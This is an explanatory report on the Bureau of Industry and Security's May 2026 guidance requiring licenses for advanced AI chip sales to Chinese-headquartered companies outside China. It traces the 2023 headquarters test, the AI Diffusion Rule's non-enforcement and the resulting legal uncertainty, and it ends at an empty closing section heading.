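# The May 2026 US guidance on AI chip sales to Chinese companies outside China

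## What are the US controls on AI chips, and whom do they cover?

On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology, said that sellers need a license to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) calls this a clarification. The requirement dates from November 17, 2023, but people had been asking whether BIS still enforced it for the most powerful chips.

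### How US law reaches a chip

BIS's rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR include a list of controlled goods, software and technology, in which every entry has a code. AI chips are in entry 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them are in 4A090. A license requirement means that an item may not be sent to a given place or user, or for a given use, without BIS's permission. Commerce alone investigates violations, both civil and criminal, and enforces the rules, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

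BIS can approve sales that require a license. It decides each application under a published policy, which for Chinese buyers of AI chips has mostly been a "presumption of denial", meaning that an applicant should expect a refusal. The one large exception is for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS reviews applications to send these chips to China and Macau case by case. One condition is that shipments there may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.

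The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so the controls still apply to a chip long after its first sale. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 734.14* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, as when a data center in Malaysia sells its servers to another company there.

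Most leading AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a server builder may ship them straight to Malaysia. Such a chip comes under US law through the foreign direct product rule, which has a product test and a destination test. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the January 2025 regulation, gives the wording. A chip passes the product test if it is on the control list and is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software. It also passes if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself such a product. A major component is equipment essential to production, so a single etching machine built with US technology can be enough, and the factories that make leading AI chips all use American machines.

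In October 2023, the destination test covered a list of countries of concern, plus any other country if the buyer was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. In January 2025, BIS widened the test to every destination. BIS kept that worldwide reach when it rescinded most of the surrounding rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So the server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is "subject to the EAR", but whether its seller needs a license depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who is buying.

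### Which chips count

BIS sorts the chips into a more powerful class, ".a" (3A090.a, and 4A090.a for computers containing the chips), and a less powerful class, ".b". The class depends on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of raw computing power, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Some related entries, ending in ".z", cover products that are on the control list for another reason, such as encryption, but also contain a chip above the thresholds. The guidance calls all of these "advanced computing items".

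| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| ".a" | 4,800 or more | any |
| ".a" | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| ".b" | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| ".b" | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The formula for TPP, as it stands in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

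added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Since a manufacturer's datasheet normally counts both operations already, the sum reduces to trillions of operations per second times bits. BIS's own example is a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which scores exactly 4,800. So does one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

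Nvidia, for example, lists the most powerful version of its H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts only dense calculation, without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the ".a" threshold.

Newer chips exceed the threshold by much more. On their makers' dense 8-bit figures, Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000, and AMD's MI350X scores at least about 37,000. Nvidia's Rubin scores roughly 140,000, about 29 times the threshold. Nobody selling these chips could honestly doubt which class they fall in. The borderline chips are ones that companies design to score near the limits. Nvidia's H20, a reduced chip for the Chinese market, scores just under 2,400 and so falls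 outside both classes, though BIS separately imposed a license requirement on it in April 2025.

Performance density limits are meant to prevent another workaround, in which a buyer orders a larger number of small chips, each under the TPP limit, and links them into something equally powerful. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on 250 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 6.4, which makes it a ".a" item. If the same computing power is spread over 400 square millimeters, the density drops to 4 and the chip is a ".b" item. At 600 square millimeters, it is in neither class.

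Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both classes if they score under 4,800. Sellers to China may be able to use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing for ".b" data-center chips and for gaming chips that score over 4,800. Under the exception, they give BIS 25 days' notice instead of getting a license, and the government can object. The exception does not cover ".a" data-center chips, which are the ones at issue here.

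### Place, user and use

The EAR put countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 consists of the roughly two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Burma, Sudan and Zimbabwe. China here includes Hong Kong but not Macau, which is why the rules name Macau separately. BIS extended its China chip controls to Macau in January 2023, citing its status as a Special Administrative Region of China and the risk that goods would pass from there to the mainland. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology. Together, these two groups include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, among others. Malaysia is in none of the three groups.

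BIS can require a license for a sale based on where the item is going (a destination control), who will receive it (an end-user control), or what the recipient will do with it, such as build a supercomputer (an end-use control). A single sale can trigger more than one of these controls.

The argument over the May 2026 guidance depends on this distinction. The rule on Chinese-headquartered buyers (the "headquarters test" below) is by nature a control on the user. BIS filed it under "end-use" controls in 2023, then described the same provision as an "end-user control" in 2026. More important, in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for ".a" chips worldwide, moved the ".a" half of the test into a section of the EAR built around destinations. BIS stopped enforcing that rule four months later.

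The section also affects who is liable. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that the original test applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were destined for a company with a restricted headquarters. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The destination section has no such condition, so a seller who ships a ".a" chip to a Chinese-owned company without a license can be liable under it even if the seller had no idea who owned the buyer.

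### What changed in October 2023

BIS first restricted AI chips on October 7, 2022, with controls on shipments to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, rewrote those controls. It introduced the TPP and density thresholds because BIS had learned that some chips below the old limits were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models. It also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to most of the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, to make it harder to pass chips through third countries.

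BIS introduced the headquarters test in the same package. It cited credible press and other open reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers outside China. Controls based only on destination could not stop this, because a Chinese cloud company could set up servers in a country where no license was needed, train its models there and bring home the results. BIS therefore required a license for advanced computing items going to places where the destination alone would not have triggered one, including close US allies, if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

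For a ".a" data-center chip, the position from November 17, 2023 was as follows.

| Buyer | License needed? | Why | BIS's starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Yes | destination | denial |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | destination | approval |
| Chinese-owned company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | destination | denial |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No | | |
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Yes | headquarters test | denial |

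The last row later came into doubt. In Saudi Arabia, a Chinese-owned buyer needs a license because of its location, and its ownership only makes approval less likely. In Malaysia, the license requirement depends entirely on the headquarters test. Without that test, a Chinese technology company's subsidiary there could buy the same chips as a Malaysian company.

BIS justifies the controls on military grounds. It argues that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and speed up battlefield decisions and surveillance, and that China wants the chips to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. The main objection is that American companies may lose the market without China losing computing power, because foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, will supply the chips instead. A member of Congress raised this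 concern with BIS for a constituent during the 2022 comment period, and other commenters feared that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. BIS replied that it shared the concern about an uneven playing field and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible. That reply addresses how broad the controls are, but it doesn't really answer the objection about substitution, which depends on how good Chinese chips become and how soon.

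### Four ways to get computing power abroad

A Chinese company that wants AI computing power outside China can buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, rent them, have a foundry make chips it designed, or smuggle chips. People often conflate these routes, but the law treats them very differently.

The headquarters test addresses purchases made through a subsidiary, which are the subject of the May 2026 guidance. The test applies even if the subsidiary is open about who owns it. The seller must trace the chain of ownership to the ultimate parent and apply for a license if that parent is in China.

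Customers can rent chips over a network while the chips stay with their owner. If a Malaysian company buys servers and rents them to a customer in Beijing this way, the company passes the headquarters test and ships nothing to the customer. In 2023, BIS asked the public whether cloud providers should face further rules over customers who train large models, but it did not restrict such rentals then. In November 2026, BIS (2026) described the problem as remote arrangements that get around existing restrictions. Its new rule that month required sellers to seek a license for chips going to data centers that rent computing power to such customers on a large scale.

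A Chinese company that designs its own AI chip needs a foundry, a manufacturer such as TSMC, to make it, and the foundry may not know how powerful the finished chip will be. The foreign direct product rule can still cover the chip because the foundry's machines depend on US technology. In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat an order from a Chinese-headquartered customer as a warning sign if the product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 required foundries to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless specified checks show otherwise.

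Chips can be smuggled even when the rules have no gap. A buyer with acceptable ownership orders the chips, perhaps with false papers about where they will be used, and then passes them to a company that could not legally have bought them. This is an unlicensed reexport or in-country transfer, which was illegal both before and after May 31, 2026. BIS can make the first purchase harder. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) did this by requiring a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller files reports.

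## How did a 2025 decision put sales to Chinese subsidiaries in doubt?

Suppose a company in Taiwan builds servers around Nvidia's best chips and sells them to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. It makes the same sale in early 2024, late 2025, and June 2026. BIS says the seller needed a license each time, but the paragraph of the EAR that required the license changed over that period. By late 2025, the only paragraph covering the sale was part of a rule that BIS had publicly told its officials not to enforce.

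The seller in this example is a server maker for a reason. Nvidia and AMD are under separate controls of their own on sales to Chinese customers anywhere, according to Mackenzie Hawkins, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026. The doubt therefore didn't extend to chips that Nvidia shipped directly. It concerned the companies that assemble the chips into servers, which is how customers usually buy them. (In early 2024 the servers would have held H100s, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips were not yet shipping. Both generations are ".a" items, so the rules treat them alike.)

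### November 2023: a control on the buyer

Under the rules that BIS introduced on November 17, 2023, section 742.6 of the EAR applied the destination control to 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East. Section 744.23(a)(3) applied the headquarters test to all other countries.

Malaysia was not one of the 45, so the early 2024 sale came under § 744.23(a)(3), which applied to both ".a" and ".b" items. If the server maker knew who owned its customer, it had to apply for a license.

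### January 2025: a license requirement for the whole world

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from the military and intelligence services of particular countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) addressed the much broader concern of where in the world anyone could assemble the very large clusters of chips that train leading AI models. The rule therefore required a license to send ".a" chips to any buyer in any country. It also put the first controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

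BIS then eased the requirement for most buyers, by different amounts depending on the country. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy for use in those places without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions. For China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, the strict rules stayed as they were. Everywhere else, from Switzerland and Poland to India and Malaysia, BIS set limits on computing power:

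- A country could receive up to 790 million TPP under ordinary licenses from 2025 through 2027. That is roughly 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.
- A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 750 B200s, under an exception for small orders.
- A data center company that passed a security review could get its own allowance in each country, which rose to about 5 billion TPP by 2027, or some 140,000 B200s.

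Chinese-headquartered companies could use none of these routes. The rule was a big change for a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia, which had previously been able to buy the chips freely. Almost nothing changed in practice for a Chinese-owned subsidiary there, because its supplier had already needed a license, with a presumption of denial, and would still need one on the same terms. BIS again cited purchases through such subsidiaries as one reason for making the requirement worldwide.

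BIS split the old destination control in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) into two parts. Part (A) required a license for ".a" items going anywhere in the world, and part (B) kept the ".b" control limited to the same countries as before. Part (A) made § 744.23(a)(3) redundant for ".a" items, because that provision had only applied to destinations § 742.6 didn't cover. BIS therefore removed the ".a" items from § 744.23(a)(3) and kept the ".b" items in it.

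BIS later said this had "transferred" the requirement from one section to the other. That fairly describes the effect the rule would have had, but the rule did not move the wording about headquarters. In eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online copy of § 742.6 as it stood on June 8, 2026, part (A) requires a license for the listed items "to or within any destination worldwide" and doesn't mention the buyer's headquarters. Chinese ownership comes up only later, at (b)(10)(iii), where BIS explains how it will decide applications. Under that passage, an application for a Chinese subsidiary will probably fail, but the passage does not itself require anyone to apply.

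As long as BIS meant to enforce the whole rule, it had no need to name Chinese subsidiaries separately, because the rule's requirement already covered every buyer in the world.

### May 2025: BIS stops enforcing the rule

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply. It cited the Export Control Reform Act, which calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and said the delay would let companies study the rule and comment on it. Companies could use the new exceptions immediately, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The delay also gave the incoming Trump administration almost four months to get rid of the rule before anyone had to comply with its new requirements.

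On May 13, 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, BIS put out a press release under the heading *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*. In its key sentence, BIS said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, "has instructed BIS enforcement officials not to enforce" the rule. BIS added that it "plans to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission" and would issue a replacement in the future.

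The administration's two main stated reasons were that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler also called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Hawkins adds that Trump's team disliked how complex the framework was. For instance, an American cloud company with worldwide approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

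These objections are all to the quotas and the worldwide reach, and none is a reason to let a Chinese company's subsidiary buy Blackwell servers in Malaysia. Kessler said in the same statement that the administration would keep American AI technology away from "our adversaries". BIS also issued guidance that day on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and chip smuggling. So it seems very unlikely that BIS meant to allow sales to Chinese subsidiaries.

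But the release contained no exception to the non-enforcement policy for buyers headquartered in China. BIS did not say that the November 2023 requirement would continue, or mention that the ".a" half of the headquarters test now existed only in the rule BIS was dropping.

The other measures did not fill the gap. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that the policy statement on AI training relied on the "catch-all" controls in Part 744 of the EAR. These controls can require a license for almost any item, but they depend on what the seller knows about a forbidden use or user, such as a weapons program. They would not necessarily cover a Chinese internet company renting out servers in Malaysia.

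BIS published an updated version of the release within days, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (May 16, 2025). The version on BIS's website still has no exception for Chinese-headquartered buyers.

A year later, BIS summarized the announcement slightly differently, writing that in May 2025 it had said it would not enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". If BIS had suspended only what was new in January 2025, sellers still needed a license to sell to a Chinese subsidiary, because that duty dated from 2023. But in the 2025 release, BIS told officials not to enforce the rule, without separating its new parts from its old ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* read the instruction as covering the rule and its license and compliance requirements due to start on May 15, which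 included the worldwide requirement in part (A). A seller considering the Malaysian sale could reasonably wonder whether the license duty still applied, since it predated the rule but was now in a new paragraph.

### Why the weaker chips were not in doubt

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule made no difference to sellers of ".b" items. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a copy of § 744.23 last updated in February 2025, still requires a license for ".b" items going to a Chinese-headquartered company outside the 45 countries, and gives a Chinese cloud provider abroad as an example. The AI Diffusion Rule had changed this requirement only by removing the ".a" items, so sellers of ".b" items had the same duty before and after it.

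The same section had a headquarters test for high-bandwidth memory, and that too stayed in force.

The table follows the Malaysian sale through the three dates, with a ".b" server for comparison.

| Date of sale | Provision covering the ".a" server | Had BIS said it was enforcing it? | Provision covering a ".b" server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | § 744.23(a)(3)(i) | Yes, from November 17, 2023 | § 744.23(a)(3)(i) |
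| Late 2025 | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | No. BIS had said it would not enforce the rule that created this provision | § 744.23(a)(3)(i), still in force |
| June 2026 | § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | Yes, for Chinese-headquartered buyers, from May 31, 2026 | § 744.23(a)(3)(i), still in force |

If the May announcement is read literally, the late 2025 row has a strange result, with stricter rules for some less powerful chips. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 3 is a ".b" item. The server maker would have needed a license to sell it to the Malaysian subsidiary, or at least the 25-day notice to BIS under the Notified Advanced Computing exception. It would have needed neither to sell the same customer a B200, which has twelve times the computing power.

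Nobody would design a control like that on purpose, which is a good reason to think BIS never intended it. But that doesn't settle what the law required, and officials and export lawyers later disagreed about it.

### Forty-five countries and everyone else

Taken literally, the announcement would have meant that BIS was enforcing none of the rule, including the general license requirement for sending Blackwell servers to Beijing. Before January 2025, § 742.6 required a license for ".a" chips going to China because China was one of the 45 countries. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced that text with the worldwide requirement in part (A), so direct sales to China then depended on part (A) too.

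Hardly anyone read it that way. Hawkins reports that people widely understood BIS to be continuing the controls on the 45 countries, for all customers there. BIS said nothing about customers in the rest of the world. The release mentioned neither the 45 countries nor Chinese subsidiaries, so the industry had in effect restored part of the pre-2025 system on its own.

This weakens the case for a literal reading, because a seller who accepted that the old destination controls had survived could hardly cite the release's literal wording as proof that the old headquarters test had ended. The two cases still differ somewhat. Selling top chips directly to China would have contradicted the administration's stated China policy, whereas Malaysia appeared to be one of the friendly countries the announcement was meant to help, so a seller who checked only the destination would have found no reason to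 stop.

In late 2025, the server maker's compliance officer would have found that section 744.23, which used to contain the headquarters test, now listed only ".b" items. Section 742.6 required a license for the Blackwell servers, but it also required one for the same servers going to a Malaysian-owned bank or a Canadian university, and it was widely known that BIS was not enforcing that. To conclude that the sale still needed a license, the officer had to know the history of the paragraph and assume that one part of it still applied, although BIS had not said so.

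Some companies assumed the license requirement still applied. Hawkins reports that firms kept applying for licenses to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, in Malaysia. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the company's partners had consistently acted as though there was no loophole. But some Trump administration officials and export control practitioners said privately that the requirement was not in effect until BIS issued its guidance in May 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* also traces the uncertainty to the non-enforcement announcement, which left the industry unsure whether BIS had also suspended the older controls on particular buyers.

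The decision also raised doubt about foundries that make advanced chips for Chinese designers, because the Foundry Due Diligence Rule relied on the worldwide requirement.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS could have removed the doubt by carrying out the rescission it had announced. Agencies normally rescind a rule by publishing another one that reverses its changes to the regulations. A plain reversal would have put the ".a" items back into § 744.23(a)(3), next to the ".b" items, and restored the old list of 45 countries in § 742.6. BIS instead declined to enforce the rule, which left the January 2025 changes to the regulations in place.

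Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* observed at the time that the release gave no timetable and did not indicate what the replacement would contain. BIS (2025) listed the project in the federal government's spring 2025 agenda of planned rules as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but no such rule appeared that year. BIS twice drafted rules that would have made the questions about subsidiaries and foundries obsolete, according to Hawkins, but it had put neither into effect when the argument began in mid-2026.

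Hawkins attributes the "patchwork of unclear and inconsistent policies" to months of fighting inside the administration over whether China should be able to buy leading-edge technology. The timing fits, because any full replacement rule had to take a position on Chinese buyers while the administration was changing its own, most visibly when it opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026. Industry probably also put little pressure on the administration to complete a replacement, since non-enforcement had already freed companies selling to Malaysia, India or Poland from the quotas. However, Hawkins's explanation relies on unnamed people describing confidential discussions, and the explanation about industry pressure is an inference.

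BIS amended § 742.6 while the rescission was still pending. The H200 policy is in (b)(10)(iii), the same passage that sets out how BIS decides applications under part (A). The policy allows case-by-case review for exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, but only if the user is located in China or Macau. On paper, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s delivered to Shanghai than to its subsidiary in Malaysia.

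The amendment shows that BIS was still running a licensing system based on part (A) in early 2026, at least for China itself, but it did not specify who else had to apply. In June 2026 the eCFR still contained the worldwide license requirement and even the quota of 790 million TPP per country, more than a year after BIS had disavowed them.

The doubt about sales to Chinese subsidiaries lasted about twelve and a half months, from May 13, 2025 to May 31, 2026. Some press reports give 18 months, but that is roughly how long BIS took to formally rescind most of the rule, on November 19, 2026.

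## What does the guidance of May 31, 2026 say, and why was it issued on a Sunday?

On Friday, May 29, 2026, an unsigned paper titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. By Sunday, BIS had posted two pages of guidance on its website to address the doubt about Chinese subsidiaries, which it had left unresolved for a year.

### From Friday to Sunday

On May 12, GAO decided that BIS's 2025 announcement of the non-enforcement policy was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, write that the decision added to the confusion, though its practical effect was probably small because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

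Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters report that the paper listed no author. According to Hawkins, people outside the Trump administration wrote it, and it spread quickly through the government. Neither report names these people.

The paper argued that the May 2025 decision allowed server makers to sell advanced chips to Chinese firms in most countries outside China without a license, and allowed foundries to make advanced chips for Chinese firms. It concluded that the United States now had, in effect, no restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips. This was somewhat overstated, since Nvidia and AMD were under separate controls and hardly anyone thought that Blackwell servers could be shipped directly to China. But a Chinese company that could buy as many servers as it liked in Malaysia, and use them from China over a network, would have had almost the same access as if the servers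 were in China.

Officials were most alarmed by the paper's allegation that in spring 2026 BIS had confirmed to a company that it needed no license to ship advanced chips to Chinese customers in most countries. BIS had allegedly done so in a written advisory opinion, which is an official answer to a question about how the rules apply. If so, that company had written permission while its competitors had to guess whether they needed a license. The paper gave no evidence for the claim, and a BIS official told Hawkins it was false.

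Someone at the Commerce Department was apparently looking at the problem by Friday evening. One link in the BIS document still has the wrapper, including a time stamp, that Microsoft's email filter adds to links in messages. The stamp decodes to 7:58 p.m. in Washington on May 29, and the link leads to the paragraph of the EAR that BIS relied on two days later. This doesn't show when BIS started drafting or whether the paper prompted the email, but the timing is consistent with the paper having prompted it.

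Accounts differ slightly on when BIS posted the guidance that Sunday. Hawkins says it was in the morning. *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump* (Alper, 2026) quotes a statement in which Senator Elizabeth Warren dates the news to the afternoon, which may be when she heard it. BIS had posted the guidance by 4:36 p.m. Washington time, when Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) summarized a Reuters story about it.

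BIS has not publicly explained why it issued the guidance on a Sunday. A spokesperson told Freifeld and Potkin only that the guidance clarified license requirements in place since 2023, and that BIS would keep enforcing export controls rigorously to protect critical American technology. Hawkins describes confusion and outrage over the paper from the White House to Congress, ending in the Sunday notice. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on chip policy, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that BIS almost never issues guidance on a Sunday, and that it did so this time because the problem was huge and the administration had never meant to allow the sales. McGuire openly criticizes the administration's chip policy, but Hawkins's unnamed sources also describe an agency reacting in a hurry.

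The guidance may also have been issued on a Sunday so that it would be out before server makers in Taiwan opened for the week, since Sunday afternoon in Washington is early Monday there. This is an inference from the time difference, and no official has given this reason.

The rush doesn't show which side was right about the law. BIS would have wanted to act quickly if it had accidentally allowed the sales, but also if the sales had always been illegal and a paper saying otherwise was going around.

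### Who needs a license, and for what

BIS opens with the headquarters test, which covers companies "even if the entities themselves are located outside Country Group D:5 or Macau". A company is covered if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. For example, a company run from Singapore is covered if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

BIS does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* notes that lawyers have wondered since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. A joint venture owned half by a Chinese company and half by a Malaysian one, for example, would be hard to classify. BIS uses "an ultimate parent company" in its first sentence and "ultimate parent companies" later, which Baker McKenzie thinks arguably prolongs the debate.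 The plural may simply match the plural noun before it.

The opening sentence of the guidance mentions only exports, but Hogan Lovells reads the guidance as also covering reexports and in-country transfers, as the underlying controls do. BIS limits the requirement to destinations outside the United States, so the guidance does not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary that buys servers in Virginia and runs them there.

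In the second paragraph, BIS briefly recounts the history of the requirement and notes that the 2023 control covered both the ".a" and ".b" classes. But the question BIS then answers is only about ".a" items.

This left the scope somewhat unclear. Rosenbaum and Levitt describe the guidance as covering both classes, as does Hogan Lovells, while Baker McKenzie treats it as covering only ".a" items. A seller to a Chinese subsidiary needs a license for either class, so the disagreement matters mainly when a seller has mistakenly sold without one, because the ".b" control applies only to a seller with "knowledge" of who is behind the buyer.

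BIS said in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), dated June 17, that the guidance covers ".a" chips and every other advanced computing item containing one, including items under the ".z" entries. A product with a Blackwell chip inside is therefore not exempt from the requirement just because it is listed as encryption equipment.

### How BIS divides the non-enforcement policy

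The third paragraph states the legal position. BIS says it had recently received questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement for ".a" items going to Chinese-headquartered companies in countries where the destination alone did not trigger a license before the AI Diffusion Rule. It replies, "The answer is yes."

BIS reasons that the requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and that in May 2025 it suspended only the rule's *new* requirements. By this reasoning, the non-enforcement policy never applied to the older requirement, even though that requirement was now in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), a paragraph the rule had created. BIS concludes that the policy "applies only to the extent such items are not for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau, or owned by an ultimate parent there.

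So BIS enforces the same paragraph against some sales and not others, depending on the buyer. The table shows the result for a ".a" data-center chip.

| Buyer | Is BIS enforcing the license requirement? | How clear is the guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Yes | Explicit |
| Chinese-owned company in Canada | Yes | Explicit |
| Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | No | Explicit |
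| Saudi-owned company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Implied only |
| German-owned data center in China | Yes | Implied only |

The last two rows show a flaw in BIS's sentence. Read alone, it would leave both sales free of enforcement, since neither buyer has a headquarters or parent in a D:5 country. BIS can't have meant that, because in describing the question it assumes that some destinations already required a license before the AI Diffusion Rule, and Saudi Arabia and China were both among them. Baker McKenzie partly fixes this by adding the condition that the chips must also be going somewhere outside Group D:5 and Macau. That covers the data center in China but not Saudi Arabia, which was under the old destination control but not in Group D:5. A year after the announcement, sellers still had to work out from context that BIS was enforcing the older country controls.

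BIS calls the requirement "preexisting", but the version in § 742.6 is stricter than the older version on which BIS bases that claim, because it lacks the "knowledge" condition. BIS officials and the people who thought license-free sales had been legal mainly disagreed about whether BIS could preserve the requirement this way at all.

The paragraph ends by telling exporters to "continue to seek BIS licenses" unless they can use a license exception listed in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii). A license exception is a standing permission to export without an individual license. Most exceptions can't be used for advanced computing items, and this provision lists those that can. In 2024 BIS amended it to say that the limits also apply to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the companies are located.

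The exceptions on the list are of little use to a company that wants to sell Blackwell servers. Notified Advanced Computing does not cover ".a" data-center chips. According to the 2024 text in the Federal Register, a related exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, allows some in-country transfers to Chinese-headquartered companies without notice, but only for specified items.

A license is also hard to get, because BIS still applies a presumption of denial to these buyers, as it confirmed that January in the Federal Register (2026). In effect, the instruction to keep applying for licenses bars most sellers from making the sale.

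### Chips already delivered

BIS says the guidance does not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced computing items if their activities otherwise comply with the EAR. This applies "until further notice from BIS".

Without such a sentence, an operator might have had to switch off its servers. The EAR's General Prohibition Ten forbids people to use, store, service or otherwise deal with an item if they know that someone violated the rules in supplying it. If a server maker lacked a required license, a data center that learned this from the guidance could have broken the law by keeping the machines running. Hogan Lovells reads the sentence as suggesting that continued operation would not violate that prohibition.

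The relief is loosely worded. BIS doesn't explain who counts as a "bona fide" operator or, as Rosenbaum and Levitt note, say when it will issue further guidance. The relief addresses operators, not the companies that sold them the hardware, and it doesn't mention buying more chips or reselling existing ones.

BIS offers sellers only a reference to § 764.5 of the EAR, which covers voluntary self-disclosure. A company that reports its own suspected violation can usually expect a lower penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* suggests that BIS may expect exporters to review their past sales, and that closer enforcement may follow. The wording is neutral. BIS does not ask anyone to come forward, offer an amnesty or set a deadline, and the next sentence only says where to find the rules on license applications. Still, a company would have no reason to disclose sales that were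 legal when it made them, so the reference fits BIS's position that the requirement never lapsed.

### What BIS left out

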